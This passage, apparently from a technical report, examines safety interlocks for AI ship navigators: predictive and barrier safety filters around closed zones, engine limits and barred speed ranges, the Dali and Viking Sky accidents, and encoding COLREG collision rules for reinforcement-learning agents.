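Most experiments with these filters test collision avoidance rather than closed areas. The results are still relevant because, in a filter, a firing range is the same kind of constraint as an island. A fixed zone is also easier to avoid than a ship because there is no movement to predict.

In a study from three years ago, Vaaler and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement learning, once with the predictive filter and once without, and tested each version in 100 random scenarios per case. In the artificial scenarios, the controller without the filter avoided collisions in 98% of runs with fixed obstacles, 96% with moving ships added, and 95% with currents and other disturbances as well. The controller with the filter avoided collisions in every run.

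The researchers then ran harder tests using maps of the Trondheim fjord area and recorded ship tracks. On a straight crossing of the fjord, the ship collided in 17% of runs without the filter and in none with it. In a narrow entrance with two-way traffic, the ship collided once with the filter. The filter's calculations had another vessel continuing in a straight line, but that vessel turned towards the ship at close range. The recorded vessels could not react, so a real crew might have avoided this collision. Among hundreds of small islands, the ship with the filter collided twice, and in some other runs it never reached its destination.

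When an AI trains behind an interlock, the filter prevents crashes, so the AI gets no penalty for actions that would have caused them. In a side experiment, Vaaler and colleagues trained versions with different penalties and then switched the filter off. A version trained with no penalty for risky behaviour finished only 23% of runs without a collision, compared with 94% for a version that received a penalty each time the filter corrected it. An AI trained without such penalties could therefore be dangerous whenever the master bypasses the interlock.

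*Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (Menges, Von Brandis and Rasheed, 2024) puts the same kind of filter into a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the vessel and the fjord, updated with live ship positions and weather data. Training was free of collisions only when the filter had information about how the obstacles moved. The twin was not connected to a real vessel, and the paper refers readers to the 2023 study for the detailed analysis, so it adds little independent evidence that the filter is safe. It does give reason for caution about data, because its predictions of other ships' positions were fairly accurate in open water but sometimes became unstable near the coast.

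The 2026 work with barrier functions includes real vessels. Paine and colleagues first simulated craft that start at the edge of a 64 m circle and all cross it at once. They compared ordinary collision avoidance based on the regulations with a barrier filter that assumes every other craft will make the worst possible move. They ran each method through 100,000 encounters.

| Method | Collisions (under 3 m) | Near misses (under 10 m) | Extra distance |
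|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rules only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% |

The combination was the safest and added little distance. For a zone interlock, this suggests that the AI should still receive the zones and plan around them, so that the filter rarely has to act.

With the filter alone, craft came within 10 m of each other 174 times, even though the filter's safety radius was 15 m. The mathematical guarantee failed in these near misses, but the gap between the 15 m safety radius and the 3 m collision distance prevented collisions. A zone interlock needs the same kind of reserve, so that a ship that strays 100 m past its margin is still well outside the zone.

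On the water, three uncrewed craft of different types repeated the exercise for about an hour with a small boat whose driver sometimes deliberately ignored the rules. The uncrewed craft avoided one another and the boat. This is good evidence that the filter works with different hulls and thrusters, but little evidence that it would work on a cargo ship, which needs 675 m to turn where these craft need only a few metres.

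Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, come closest to testing a zone, although that was not their aim. Eight small craft searched for imaginary swimmers in a 100 by 60 m area. Staying inside the area was one of several weighted goals, while a separate barrier filter kept the craft 13 m apart. In each of the six runs with eight craft, two to four craft left the area.

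According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the search behaviour can outweigh the goal of staying in bounds, and giving that goal a larger weight might help. This is the same weakness of cost terms, seen here on real vessels. Moving the boundary into the filter would be more reliable but not perfect, because even with the filter the craft came within 4 m of each other nine times in those six runs. The trials took place on a river, where currents that the model left out could push the craft together.

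### When the shape of the water defeats the filter

All three methods depend on a model of the ship. If shallow water makes the example ship's advance 30% longer, the turn takes 878 m instead of 675 m. With the same delay, current and position error as before, the ship then needs 1,206 m, so if it is only 1,003 m from the zone when the delay begins, it could end up about 200 m inside. Simplifying even a good model may invalidate its guarantee. Vaaler and colleagues calculated their terminal safe set for a linear version of the ship's equations, and they point out that designers need to check it against the full equations. The interlock could use the largest turning circle the ship might have with its present loading and water depth, or compare each real turn with the prediction and widen the margin when they differ.

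A concave zone can trap a ship even if the model is perfect. Suppose the example ship heads east into the gap of a U-shaped zone that opens to the west. A barrier function lets the ship continue, but more and more slowly, because it is still outside the boundary. The ship needs a gap about 974 m wide to turn round (750 m plus 112 m on each side). In a narrower gap, it ends up almost stationary with hardly any steering, and a current may carry it into the zone.

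Something similar happened in the island scenario, where small islands blocked the way ahead and on both sides. The only solution was to turn back and move away from the destination for a while. The controller had rarely met this situation in training, and the filter couldn't help because it only corrects commands and doesn't look for a new route.

The simplest remedy is to fill in the gap, so that the interlock treats the U as a solid block. This closes water the ship could otherwise use (3 square miles if the gap is 1 mile wide and 3 miles deep), but that hardly matters in the open sea. The gap can't be filled in if there is a port at the end of it. The route check should then let the ship enter only if it can reach the port or still has room to turn round.

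Having several zones can make the barrier rule impossible to satisfy, even if each zone has a simple shape. Suppose two zones lie 1,800 m apart with a channel between them. A ship in the middle is 900 m from each, so it is inside both 1,003 m margins, and the rule requires it to move away from both zones at once. No command can do that, although the ship would be safe holding a steady course down the channel. A margin that varies with the angle of approach solves this problem because it needs only 112 m on each side.

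The filter must also consider all the zones together. If it checked only the nearest one, it could turn the ship away from a zone to the north and towards one to the south, and back again. Paine and colleagues calculate the permitted commands for each neighbouring vessel separately and keep only those permitted for all of them. The same method works for zones, but it can leave no permitted commands. If one zone permits only courses up to 088° and another only courses from 092°, there is no safe course at the present speed.

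A safety filter therefore guarantees that the ship stays out of a zone provided that the ship starts in a safe state, the model is accurate enough and a permitted command exists at every step. For fixed zones, a predictive filter with a sound terminal set can ensure that such a command exists, because each solution includes a safe manoeuvre that the ship can finish if the next calculation fails. But a new warning can close the water around the ship between two steps, in which case the earlier plans no longer keep it out.

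When no command satisfies the safety constraint, researchers usually soften the constraint. Paine and colleagues add a slack variable, a heavily penalized number that relaxes the safety limit just enough to make some command possible. Vaaler and colleagues use soft constraints from the start so that their solver always returns an answer. This is sensible, because a filter that returns nothing leaves the ship without a command, but it also lets the filter permit a violation while appearing to work normally.

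The interlock should therefore alert the master the first time it relaxes a limit, and record by how much. It could also warn the master earlier by tracking the range of courses still open. If that range has shrunk from 180° to 20° over the last ten minutes, few courses remain, but the master may still have time to turn back. The designers have to decide separately, and beforehand, what the ship should do once no safe command is left.

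## How do limits on engine commands work as an interlock?

Speed orders already pass through more interlocks than course orders do. Large ship engines have had automatic limits for decades, and these act on every speed order, whether it comes from an officer's lever or from an AI, so an AI can't easily wreck the engine by ordering too much speed. The greater danger is that the AI plans around a speed the engine doesn't deliver, and the ship reaches a zone at the wrong time.

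### From a speed order to fuel

The example ship has one slow-speed diesel engine that drives one propeller directly, with no gearbox or clutch, which is a common arrangement on cargo ships. The propeller has fixed blades, so to move the ship astern, the control system has to stop the engine and restart it in the opposite direction with compressed air.

An order for 80 revolutions goes first to the remote control system, which may delay it or change it. The resulting target then goes to the governor, a controller that compares it with the measured shaft speed and calculates how much fuel the engine needs. If the shaft turns at 76 revolutions, the governor raises the fuel until the difference disappears. Limiters then cap the fuel at the lowest of several values:

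fuel = min(governor's demand, torque limit, air limit).

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the governor demands 70, the torque limit is 60 and the air limit is 45. The engine gets 45, the lowest of the three. As it speeds up, the turbocharger delivers more air and the air limit rises. The engine still reaches 80 revolutions per minute, but later than it would have without the limits.

These caps matter most near full speed, because the power a propeller absorbs rises roughly with the cube of its revolutions. At 80 revolutions the example ship uses 0.8³ = 51% of full power, so going from 80 to 100 almost doubles the load.

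### What each limit does to an order

*Safety control systems*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, distinguishes trip controls, which stop a machine, from limit controls, which keep it within bounds. Other protections delay or block a command. The table describes a typical slow-speed engine, but details vary by maker and settings.

| Protection | What it protects | Effect on the order | Can the bridge cancel it? |
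|---|---|---|---|
| Start interlock | People near the engine, and the engine | Refuses the start | No |
| Overspeed trip | Moving parts | Stops the engine | No |
| Torque limit | Shaft, bearings and cylinders | Clamps the fuel | Often, within a margin |
| Air limit | Cylinders and exhaust valves | Clamps the fuel | Often, within a margin |
| Load programme | Hot parts that expand unevenly | Delays the increase | Usually |
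| Barred speed range | Propeller shafting | Refuses a steady speed inside the band | Usually not |
| Slowdown | An engine with a developing fault | Clamps the revolutions | Usually |
| Shutdown | An engine close to serious damage | Stops the engine | Depends on the fault |

The best-known start interlock keeps an engine from starting while its turning gear is engaged. The turning gear is an electric motor that engineers couple to the engine to rotate it slowly during maintenance. Starting the engine in that state could destroy the gear and injure anybody nearby, so a switch blocks the starting air until somebody disengages the gear. The MASS Code's machinery chapter calls for similar protection against autonomous and remote starts.

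Start interlocks also affect emergency stops, because going full astern on this kind of ship requires a new engine start. Each start uses compressed air. The rules of the classification societies that survey ships typically require enough stored air to start a reversible engine twelve times. An AI that switched between ahead and astern with every ten-second command could, in principle, use all of that air in two minutes. The interlock should limit how often the AI may reverse the engine and keep some air for the fallback.

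Overspeed is mainly a danger in heavy seas. When the stern lifts, the propeller comes partly out of the water, loses its load and races. The governor normally cuts the fuel in time, and if it doesn't, the overspeed trip stops the engine. Torque and air limits guard against too much fuel for the shaft speed or for the available air. Without enough air, the fuel burns badly and overheats the cylinders.

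The load programme is the limit most likely to upset a voyage plan. It spreads the last part of an acceleration over many minutes so that the metal heats evenly. In the earlier example of a zone that closes in 40 minutes, a ship travelling at 14 knots clears the far side, 9 miles ahead, in 39 minutes. If the ship starts at 80 revolutions and its load programme takes 30 minutes to reach 100, it covers 11,664 m in those 30 minutes and takes another 695 seconds to cover the remaining 5,004 m at 14 knots. It then leaves the zone after 41.6 minutes, which is too late. A zone check based on the ordered speed would approve this passage, so the check needs to use the speed the engine will actually reach, minute by minute.

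An officer can usually cancel the load programme in an emergency, although this causes some extra engine wear. An AI should not be able to cancel it to avoid a detour, because that is not an emergency.

### When the nearest safe speed is the wrong one

A barred speed range exists because every firing cylinder twists the shaft slightly. At certain speeds the firing rhythm matches the shaft's natural frequency, and the twisting builds up until it can eventually crack the shaft. A formula common in class rules bars speeds from

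16 × n_c / (18 − λ) to (18 − λ) × n_c / 16,

where n_c is the critical speed and λ is the critical speed divided by full speed. If the example ship's critical speed is 60 revolutions, λ is 0.6 and the band runs from 55.2 to 65.3. In round numbers, 55 to 65 revolutions is barred. The engine may pass through the band quickly, because cracks take many cycles to grow, but it must not stay there.

Suppose the gunnery range has asked ships to avoid an area until firing ends at 15:00. At 13:52, the ship is 10 miles from that area. The AI proposes 62 revolutions per minute, which gives 8.7 knots and an arrival after 69 minutes, at 15:01. The engine interlock has to change this command because 62 revolutions per minute is a barred engine speed.

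| Revolutions | Speed | Time for 10 miles | Arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 7.6 knots | 79 minutes | 15:11 | Safe for shaft and zone |
| 62 | 8.7 knots | 69 minutes | 15:01 | Barred |
| 66 | 9.2 knots | 65 minutes | 14:57 | Area still closed |

A filter that makes the smallest possible change picks 66, which is 4 revolutions from the proposal, over 54, which is 8 away. The engine can safely run at 66, but the ship would then arrive three minutes before firing ends. The interlock must therefore repeat the zone check on the engine check's output before sending it to the engine.

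Rechecking a corrected speed once may not be enough. Suppose the engine must not run between 54 and 66 revolutions per minute, and the ship must stay at or below 63 to arrive no earlier than 15:00. If each check only corrects the other's output, the zone check lowers 66 to 63, the engine check raises 63 to 66 because that is the nearer edge of the barred band, and the two repeat this indefinitely. As with several zones, the remedy is to keep only the speeds that both checks permit. Here those are speeds up to 54, so the nearest to the proposal is 54.

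A barred range also complicates the mathematics of the safety filter, because the usual fast methods need a permitted set without gaps and the barred range splits that set in two. The filter can solve the problem once below the range and once above it, then keep the better answer that passes every check. With two barred ranges it would solve three problems, which still takes very little computation.

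The ship could still arrive at 15:01 if the AI changed its plan. It could run at 66 revolutions for 46 minutes and at 54 for the other 23, crossing the band only once, as it slows down. It could also stay at 66 and take a longer path. At that speed it covers 10.6 miles in 69 minutes, so a dog-leg would have to swing about 1.8 miles off the straight line. The master would have to approve this, because it is well outside the half-mile deviation assumed in the earlier example. The two-speed plan is better, but the AI should propose it, because adding voyage planning to the interlock would mean it was no longer simple.

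Designers should also limit how often the shaft speed crosses the band. An AI that averaged 60 revolutions per minute by switching between 54 and 66 would never settle inside the band, but it could take the shaft through the band hundreds of times a day. One solution is to require a minimum time, perhaps ten minutes, between crossings that are not urgent.

The torque or air limit can also keep the engine in the barred speed range. When the ship accelerates into a strong headwind, the propeller needs more torque than usual, and either limit may hold back the fuel just as the shaft enters the range. The interlock should detect this, bring the shaft speed back below 55 rpm and tell the AI that the higher speeds are unavailable for now.

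### A power limit that protects no machinery

Carbon rules have added another limit on engine power to many older ships. ICS, IMPA and IHMA's *Addressing the emerging risks associated with the use of shaft or engine* (2024), a paper to IMO from associations of shipowners, pilots and harbour masters, explains that IMO's pollution convention, MARPOL, requires existing ships to meet an efficiency index called EEXI. A ship may have a system that limits its power in order to comply. IMO's *2021 Guidelines on the Shaft/Engine Power Limitation System* (2021), resolution MEPC.335(76), set out the requirements for such systems.

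There are two kinds of system. ABS's *Use of a Power Reserve and Reactivation of EPL/ShaPoLi*, from the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, explains that engine power limitation can act directly in the control system of an electronically controlled engine. Shaft power limitation uses an independent torque meter and bases the limit on the measured power. To get power from torque, the system multiplies it by the shaft's speed of rotation:

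P = 2π × n × Q / 60,

with P in watts, n in revolutions per minute and Q, the torque, in newton metres.

The power above the limit is a reserve. Lloyd's Register's *Reporting overridable engine power limitation* says the crew can override the limit in an emergency and should record any use of the reserve in an onboard manual. DNV's *Use Of EPL/SHaPoLi Power Reserve* reminds operators to log every release of the reserve, even if the ship did not use it. Logging every release is a useful model for other overrides, because a log of only the power used would not show how often someone removed the limit.

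ABS explains in a regulatory update that the power reserve may be used only to secure the safety of a ship or save life at sea, and lists bad weather, ice, search and rescue, and avoiding pirates as permitted reasons. The list does not name avoiding a collision, although that plainly secures the ship's safety. ABS adds that several U.S. Coast Guard sectors (regional commands) have issued guidance on overriding the limit while a pilot is on board.

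Suppose the example ship may use 70% of its full power. Its top speed in calm water falls to 100 × 0.7^(1/3) = 89 revolutions, or 12.4 knots. In the earlier gunnery example, the ship left the zone at 08:56, before firing started at 09:00. At 12.4 knots, it would leave at about 09:06. Getting past a zone before it closes is a commercial reason, so the AI is not allowed to plan on using the reserve power and must wait or go round. If the ship is already inside the zone and firing is about to begin, using the reserve is legitimate.

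The interlock should store the reason for each limit along with its value, because exceeding some limits is more harmful than exceeding others. In an emergency, exceeding a carbon limit only has to be logged, but exceeding a torque limit can damage the ship's only engine.

Limiting a ship's power can also make the interlock's data out of date. According to *Technical Circular No. 031* from IRClass, the Indian classification society, ships need not repeat their manoeuvring trials after limiting their power. If a ship does repeat them, the new stopping distances and turning circles go into its manoeuvring booklet. Otherwise, the booklet may still describe the ship at full power. For the example ship, the booklet's stopping distance could then be too long, because the ship approaches more slowly, or too short, because it may have less power astern. Only new trials would show whether 2,250 m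 is still enough.

### A warning before the engine slows or stops

Slowdowns and shutdowns differ from the other limits because a fault triggers them, and the fault may come at the worst moment for navigation. For ships built since July 2004, regulation 31 of SOLAS chapter II-1 requires the automation to warn the officer on watch of an imminent slowdown or shutdown in time to assess the navigational circumstances, and to give the officer a chance to intervene. Unlike the 1999 draft, the regulation makes an exception when intervention would lead to total failure of the engine or propulsion equipment within a short time, as with overspeed.

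Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* allows automatic shutdown of propulsion only in cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. If a ship has an override, it must be designed to prevent accidental use and must give a visible signal when active. American rules require an alarm in the machinery spaces and at the remote-control location whenever a safety control operates automatically.

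Whether to cancel an engine slowdown can depend on where the ship is, as the gunnery zone shows. Suppose the example ship is crossing the zone at 14 knots, and at 08:35 a fault triggers a slowdown to 40 rpm, or 5.6 knots. The far edge is 4.8 miles away, so the ship would leave at 09:27. Turning for the northern or southern edge, 3 miles away, would get it out at about 09:07. If somebody cancels the slowdown and the engine runs for another 21 minutes without failing, the ship would be out at 08:56. The engine's own control system has no data on the firing range, and a person needs more than a few seconds to work out these options.

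On a ship with an AI navigator, the warning should therefore also go to the zone interlock, which can recalculate the exit times before the officer finds the right screen. The interlock can then display the choice as "09:27 if you accept the slowdown, 08:56 if you cancel it". The ship's override rules determine who may make that choice.

### The Dali and the six-second button

The container ship Dali lost power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, and six highway workers died. The US accident investigator's report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (NTSB, 2025), traces the first blackout to a loose signal wire in a switchboard. The engine's automatic protection cut the propulsion but did not cause the blackout.

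The ship had a single slow-speed engine that drove its propeller directly. The crew could not cancel the control system's shutdowns for overspeed or low lubricating oil pressure. They could cancel a shutdown for low cooling water pressure, but only within 6 seconds and only from the station in control of the engine, which was the bridge that night. If they had cancelled it, the engine would have kept running at 40% of its rated speed, or 32 revolutions a minute.

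| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:25:00 | The low-voltage supply fails, and the cooling water and steering pumps stop |
| 01:25:08 | The engine shuts down because of low cooling water pressure |
| 01:25:58 | The crew restores the low-voltage supply, and the rudder works again |
| 01:26:43 | Earliest automatic restart of the cooling water pumps, 45 seconds after the supply returned |
| About 01:27:02 | Fuel pressure to the generators falls, and a second blackout follows |
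| About 01:29 | The ship strikes the pier |

The NTSB considers it unrealistic to expect the bridge team to cancel the engine shutdown within 6 seconds during a blackout, with many other alarms sounding. The shipyard, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, told investigators that the cancel button was for false alarms and faulty sensors. In this case the loss of cooling water pressure was real, and the blackout that caused it also made the button hard to use.

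Restarting was hardly possible either. The engine needed cooling water, and the pumps could not come back on until about 20 seconds before the fuel pressure fell. The rudder had come back earlier, but a rudder needs the flow from a turning propeller to work well at low speed. If the engine had kept running, the ship would have had both the rudder and the propeller for about a minute, at roughly the revolutions it was making before the blackout. The second blackout would then have cut them off, so it is uncertain whether the ship would have missed the pier.

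The original buyer ordered an engine that met the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that required this shutdown. By the time of delivery in 2015, the ship was under ABS rules, which did not require the shutdown but permitted it with an override, so the shipyard kept it and made it cancellable. The engine's designer told NTSB that it had not "specified or encouraged" the shutdown. The limit stayed in the control system for nine years, although no current rule required it. Owners who add an AI to an existing ship should check who, if anyone, still needs each inherited limit.

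The NTSB concluded that the configuration met classification standards when the ship was built but endangered the vessel. It recommended that the operator, Synergy, identify its ships with the same engine model and make sure those engines do not shut down automatically when cooling water pressure is low. It asked the shipyard to alert the owners of ships it had built with that engine and the original automatic shutdown setting. It also asked the U.S. Coast Guard to study ways for large single-engine cargo ships to keep propulsion and steering in restricted waters.

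An existing American rule comes close to addressing this problem by prohibiting safety trips from operating because the normal electrical supply has failed, unless stopping is the safe state. But the Dali flew Singapore's flag, and its trip reacted correctly to a pump that had lost power. The blackout still stopped the engine, so a designer should trace each shutdown back through the pumps and sensors it depends on to find which ones stop in a blackout.

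### The Viking Sky and the missing oil

Removing shutdowns is not always the answer, as the near grounding of the cruise ship Viking Sky showed five years earlier. On 23 March 2019, the ship lost all propulsion in a storm off Hustadvika, a dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. It came within about a ship's length of running aground, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024).

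On the diesel-electric Viking Sky, diesel engines drove generators that powered the propeller motors. One of the four generators was out of service. The other three had too little lubricating oil in their tanks, and as the ship rolled and pitched, the suction pipes drew in air. Oil pressure fell, and the protection systems stopped the engines, as class rules required.

The failure took 21 minutes to develop. At 13:37 one generator gave a low oil pressure alarm and automatically passed some of its load to the other two. At 13:45 it shut down, and a second generator followed within seconds. When the ship slowed to below 6 knots, its stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling, retracted automatically. The largest rolls grew from about 6° to about 12°, which must have made the oil problem worse. The crew restarted one generator at 13:56, but less than three minutes later both running generators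 stopped and the ship blacked out.

The shutdowns were probably right in this case. The engine maker told investigators that even brief exposure of the suction pipe to air can cause a pressure drop that leads to severe damage. If the engines had kept running without oil, they might not have restarted at all, whereas the crew had both propulsion motors working again after 39 minutes. The mistake was to let three engines reach the same condition at once. Each protection system responded only to its own engine and did not account for how many others were about to stop.

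Norwegian authorities disagree about how much the missing fourth generator mattered. The investigators found that without it the Viking Sky lacked the redundancy that passenger ship rules require and should not have left Tromsø. The Norwegian Maritime Authority argues in its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* that those rules were not the issue, because all four oil tanks had too little oil. The investigators accept that a fourth generator with equally little oil might not have prevented the blackout, but they do not accept that this excuses sailing without it.

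The investigators issued 14 recommendations. Several concern the oil tanks, whose design did not meet the SOLAS requirement to work at large angles of roll and pitch. The investigators recommended that the owner correct the tanks and that IACS develop guidance on applying the requirement. They also recommended sensors that the crew can trust and clear instructions on oil levels.

Low oil level alarms had sounded five times in the two days before the first pressure alarm, but the engineers had stopped believing the remote readings, which often differed from their manual measurements. About 150 alarms sounded during the morning watch. After the blackout, about 1,000 sounded in ten seconds, with nothing to separate the critical ones from the rest.

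An AI navigator could make this worse if the only engine information it receives is whether propulsion is available. On the Viking Sky, propulsion would have shown as available until the blackout. The interlock should also receive the earlier alarms, and keep the ship further from danger once the same fault threatens more than one engine. The Viking Sky drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots and took 39 minutes to recover, long enough to drift 2.6 nautical miles at that speed. In similar weather, that would be a reasonable minimum distance to keep from rocks downwind after the first low-pressure alarm.

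## How can a machine check a manoeuvre against the collision regulations?

A zone's boundary and an engine's top speed can be given as numbers, but the collision regulations (COLREG) contain few. An interlock still has to apply the regulations, because a correction that keeps the ship out of a zone may turn it towards another ship. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor.

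### What the rules require

Rules 5 to 8 apply in any visibility. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout by sight, hearing and every other available means. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can take effective action and stop in time. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if an approaching ship's compass bearing hardly changes, and an officer in doubt must assume the risk exists. Rule 8 requires any avoiding action to be positive, taken in ample time and large enough to be obvious from the other ship.

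Rule 10 covers traffic separation schemes. Ships follow the direction of their lane, join it at a small angle and, if they have to cross it, steer as nearly as practicable at right angles to it. Being in a lane doesn't give a ship priority over crossing traffic.

When two power-driven ships can see each other, their duties depend on how they meet.

| Encounter | Own ship | Other ship |
|---|---|---|
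| Own ship overtakes, coming up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam (Rule 13) | Keeps clear, on either side | Keeps course and speed |
| Head-on, or nearly so (Rule 14) | Turns to starboard | Turns to starboard |
| Crossing, other ship to starboard (Rule 15) | Keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead | Keeps course and speed |
| Crossing, other ship to port (Rule 15) | Keeps course and speed | Keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead |

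The ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The other is the stand-on vessel, whose duty under Rule 17 changes as the ships get closer. At first it must hold its course and speed. It may act once the give-way vessel is clearly not keeping clear, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. In a crossing, it should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side if it can avoid doing so.

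In fog, Rule 19 replaces the give-way and stand-on duties for ships that cannot see each other, so neither ship is the stand-on vessel. A check that assigned roles from radar positions alone would therefore require some ships to hold their course when they should act to avoid a collision.

Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and it holds the crew responsible for neglecting the ordinary practice of seamen even if they followed those rules.

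### Calculating the closest point of approach

The basic measurement is how close two ships will get if neither changes course or speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship, and w its velocity minus own ship's velocity. The time until the closest point of approach, and the distance then, are

t = −(r · w) / (w · w)

d = |r + w × t|,

where the dot means multiplying the two east components and the two north components and adding the results. A negative t means that the ships are already moving apart. If both have the same course and speed, w is zero and the distance stays constant, so the program has to treat that case separately.

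Suppose the example ship is heading north at 14 knots. Another ship, 4 miles east and 3 miles north of it, is heading west at 14 knots. Then r = (4, 3) and w = (−14, −14), which gives

t = 98 / 392 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes

r + w × t = (0.5, −0.5)

d = 0.71 miles.

At the closest point, the other ship is south-east of own ship, so own ship has already crossed ahead of it. The other ship is to starboard, so under Rule 15 own ship is the give-way vessel and should avoid crossing ahead.

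But Rule 15 applies only if there is a risk of collision, and officers could disagree about whether there is one here. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) cites an analysis of 13 days of ship tracks in Norwegian waters, where ships that took avoiding action passed each other at about 0.6 miles on average. It also cites a radar plotting standard that allows an error of 0.3 miles in the closest approach, so the true distance in this case could be from about 0.4 to 1.0 miles.

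Suppose the interlock requires at least 1 mile. The table shows what happens if own ship changes course at once and keeps its speed, ignoring the time the turn takes.

| New course | Closest approach | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|
| 353° (7° to port) | 1.0 miles | Ahead |
| 000° (no change) | 0.71 miles | Ahead |
| 016° | 0 miles | Collision |
| 020° | 0.16 miles | Astern |
| 040° | 1.0 miles | Astern |
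| 060° | 1.9 miles | Astern |

A safety filter based only on distance would choose 353°, because that heading requires the smallest turn that gives a mile of clearance. The ship would cross ahead of the other vessel after a turn so small that its crew might not notice it. Turning only 16° to starboard, the direction the rules favour, would cause a collision. The interlock must therefore identify which courses the rules permit before choosing the nearest one.

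This example also shows why acting in "ample time" matters. To pass a mile astern, own ship must turn 39° if it acts at once, 59° if it waits five minutes and 114° if it waits ten.

The check can also go wrong because of its input data. Weber and colleagues point out that COLREG depends on a ship's heading and its speed through the water, while the position reports that ships broadcast give course and speed over the ground. Suppose two ships meet exactly head-on at 14 knots in a 2-knot current from the side. The current carries both ships sideways in the same direction, putting each track 8° off the ship's heading, so the tracks are 16° away from opposite. A program that used these tracks might classify the encounter as a crossing and have one ship hold its course, when both should turn to starboard.

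### Writing the rules as conditions

Before a machine can check a rule, someone has to replace the rule's vague terms with numbers. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) does this for a simulated container ship 175 m long, slightly longer than the example ship.

| Idea in the rules | Condition in the program |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | On a collision course, with less than 7 minutes to go |
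| Head-on | Courses within 5° of opposite |
| Overtaking | Approaching from behind, faster, courses within 67.5° of each other |
| A turn that others will notice | At least 20° |
| Time to see whether the encounter will last | 60 seconds |
| Time for the manoeuvre itself | 140 seconds |

Some of these numbers follow from the rules. The 67.5° limit, for example, is Rule 13's 22.5° abaft the beam, measured from dead astern instead. Others are choices, and 7 minutes is late for a cargo ship. In the Norwegian data, ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach. In the example crossing, the 7-minute condition can't be met until the ships are 2.3 miles apart, when own ship would need to turn almost 90° to pass a mile astern.

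The rules also describe sequences of events, which a check on a single moment can't capture. Krasowski and Althoff use temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G means "at all times", F means "at some time within the stated interval" and U means "until". In simplified form, the duty of the give-way vessel in a crossing becomes

G(crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s](turn to starboard) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s](no collision possible)).

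In words, whenever a crossing encounter persists, the ship must make a noticeable turn to starboard within 130 seconds, and the risk must be gone at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. The duty of the stand-on vessel is

G(stand-on ⇒ (no turn U no longer stand-on)).

The program tracks these duties with a chart of six states: no encounter, stand-on, crossing, head-on, overtaking and emergency. Because the ships' relative positions change during a manoeuvre, a ship that has started to give way keeps that role until no collision is possible or an emergency begins. For example, an overtaking ship may draw level and look like a crossing vessel, but Rule 13 obliges it to keep clear until it is well past.

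The emergency state applies when a give-way vessel takes no action. The program calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes, within set limits of speed and acceleration. If its own ship's path touches that area, a separate controller takes over and usually steers for a point behind the other ship. Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that this minimises the risk, because COLREG does not define what minimising risk means.

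### Learning agents that may choose only lawful actions

Krasowski and Althoff then applied the conditions to a reinforcement-learning agent. Every ten seconds, the agent chooses from about fifty combinations of acceleration and turning rate. In an encounter, the program removes every action that it cannot extend into a lawful manoeuvre, and the agent picks from the rest. When the agent's ship is the stand-on vessel, the agent can only hold course and speed.

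They compared this agent with two others, one penalised for collisions and the other for both collisions and behaviour that conflicted with COLREG. They trained each agent ten times from different random starts, then tested it on about 600 artificial encounters that were not in its training.

| Agent | Reached its destination | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
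| Collision and COLREG penalties | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Trained with the check | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREG penalties, check added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

Penalties for breaking the rules had little effect on collisions, which is a strong argument for a hard check. The last row shows the risk of adding an interlock to a finished AI. The check still prevented every collision, but the ship reached its destination only about half as often, probably because the check kept putting the agent in situations that were rare in its training. In 49 less critical encounters based on recorded traffic off the United States, the same agent's success rate fell only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

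The guarantee covers only two power-driven ships on the open sea. It assumes perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and a ship that turns at the ordered rate immediately, which the example ship cannot do. The agent provably follows the formal rules, but no proof can establish that a court would read COLREG the same way.

Searching for encounters in which the agent breaks a rule, then training it on those, may also help. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) reports more consistent compliance from this method, again with two vessels on the open sea.

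Model predictive control is the main alternative to a learning agent. It looks ahead in the same way as a predictive safety filter, but it chooses the commands itself instead of correcting an AI's. Many such controllers include COLREG only as a cost term. Krasowski and colleagues keep the rules separate from the steering in their traffic simulator. A rule-based program first places waypoints that describe a lawful path, and the controller then minimises

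Σ ‖sᵢ − sᵢᵈ‖,

the total difference between the ship's predicted states, sᵢ, and the desired ones, sᵢᵈ. An inspector can read the waypoints and see which rule produced them, which is much harder with a blended cost. The team tested 4,049 critical scenarios. When every ship used this model, none collided and about 97% reached their destinations.

### Language models and COLREG

Language models could help with the parts of COLREG that can't be checked by geometry alone. For example, Rule 18 requires a power-driven ship to keep clear of vessels that are fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre freely, and recognising these from lights, shapes and behaviour requires some interpretation.

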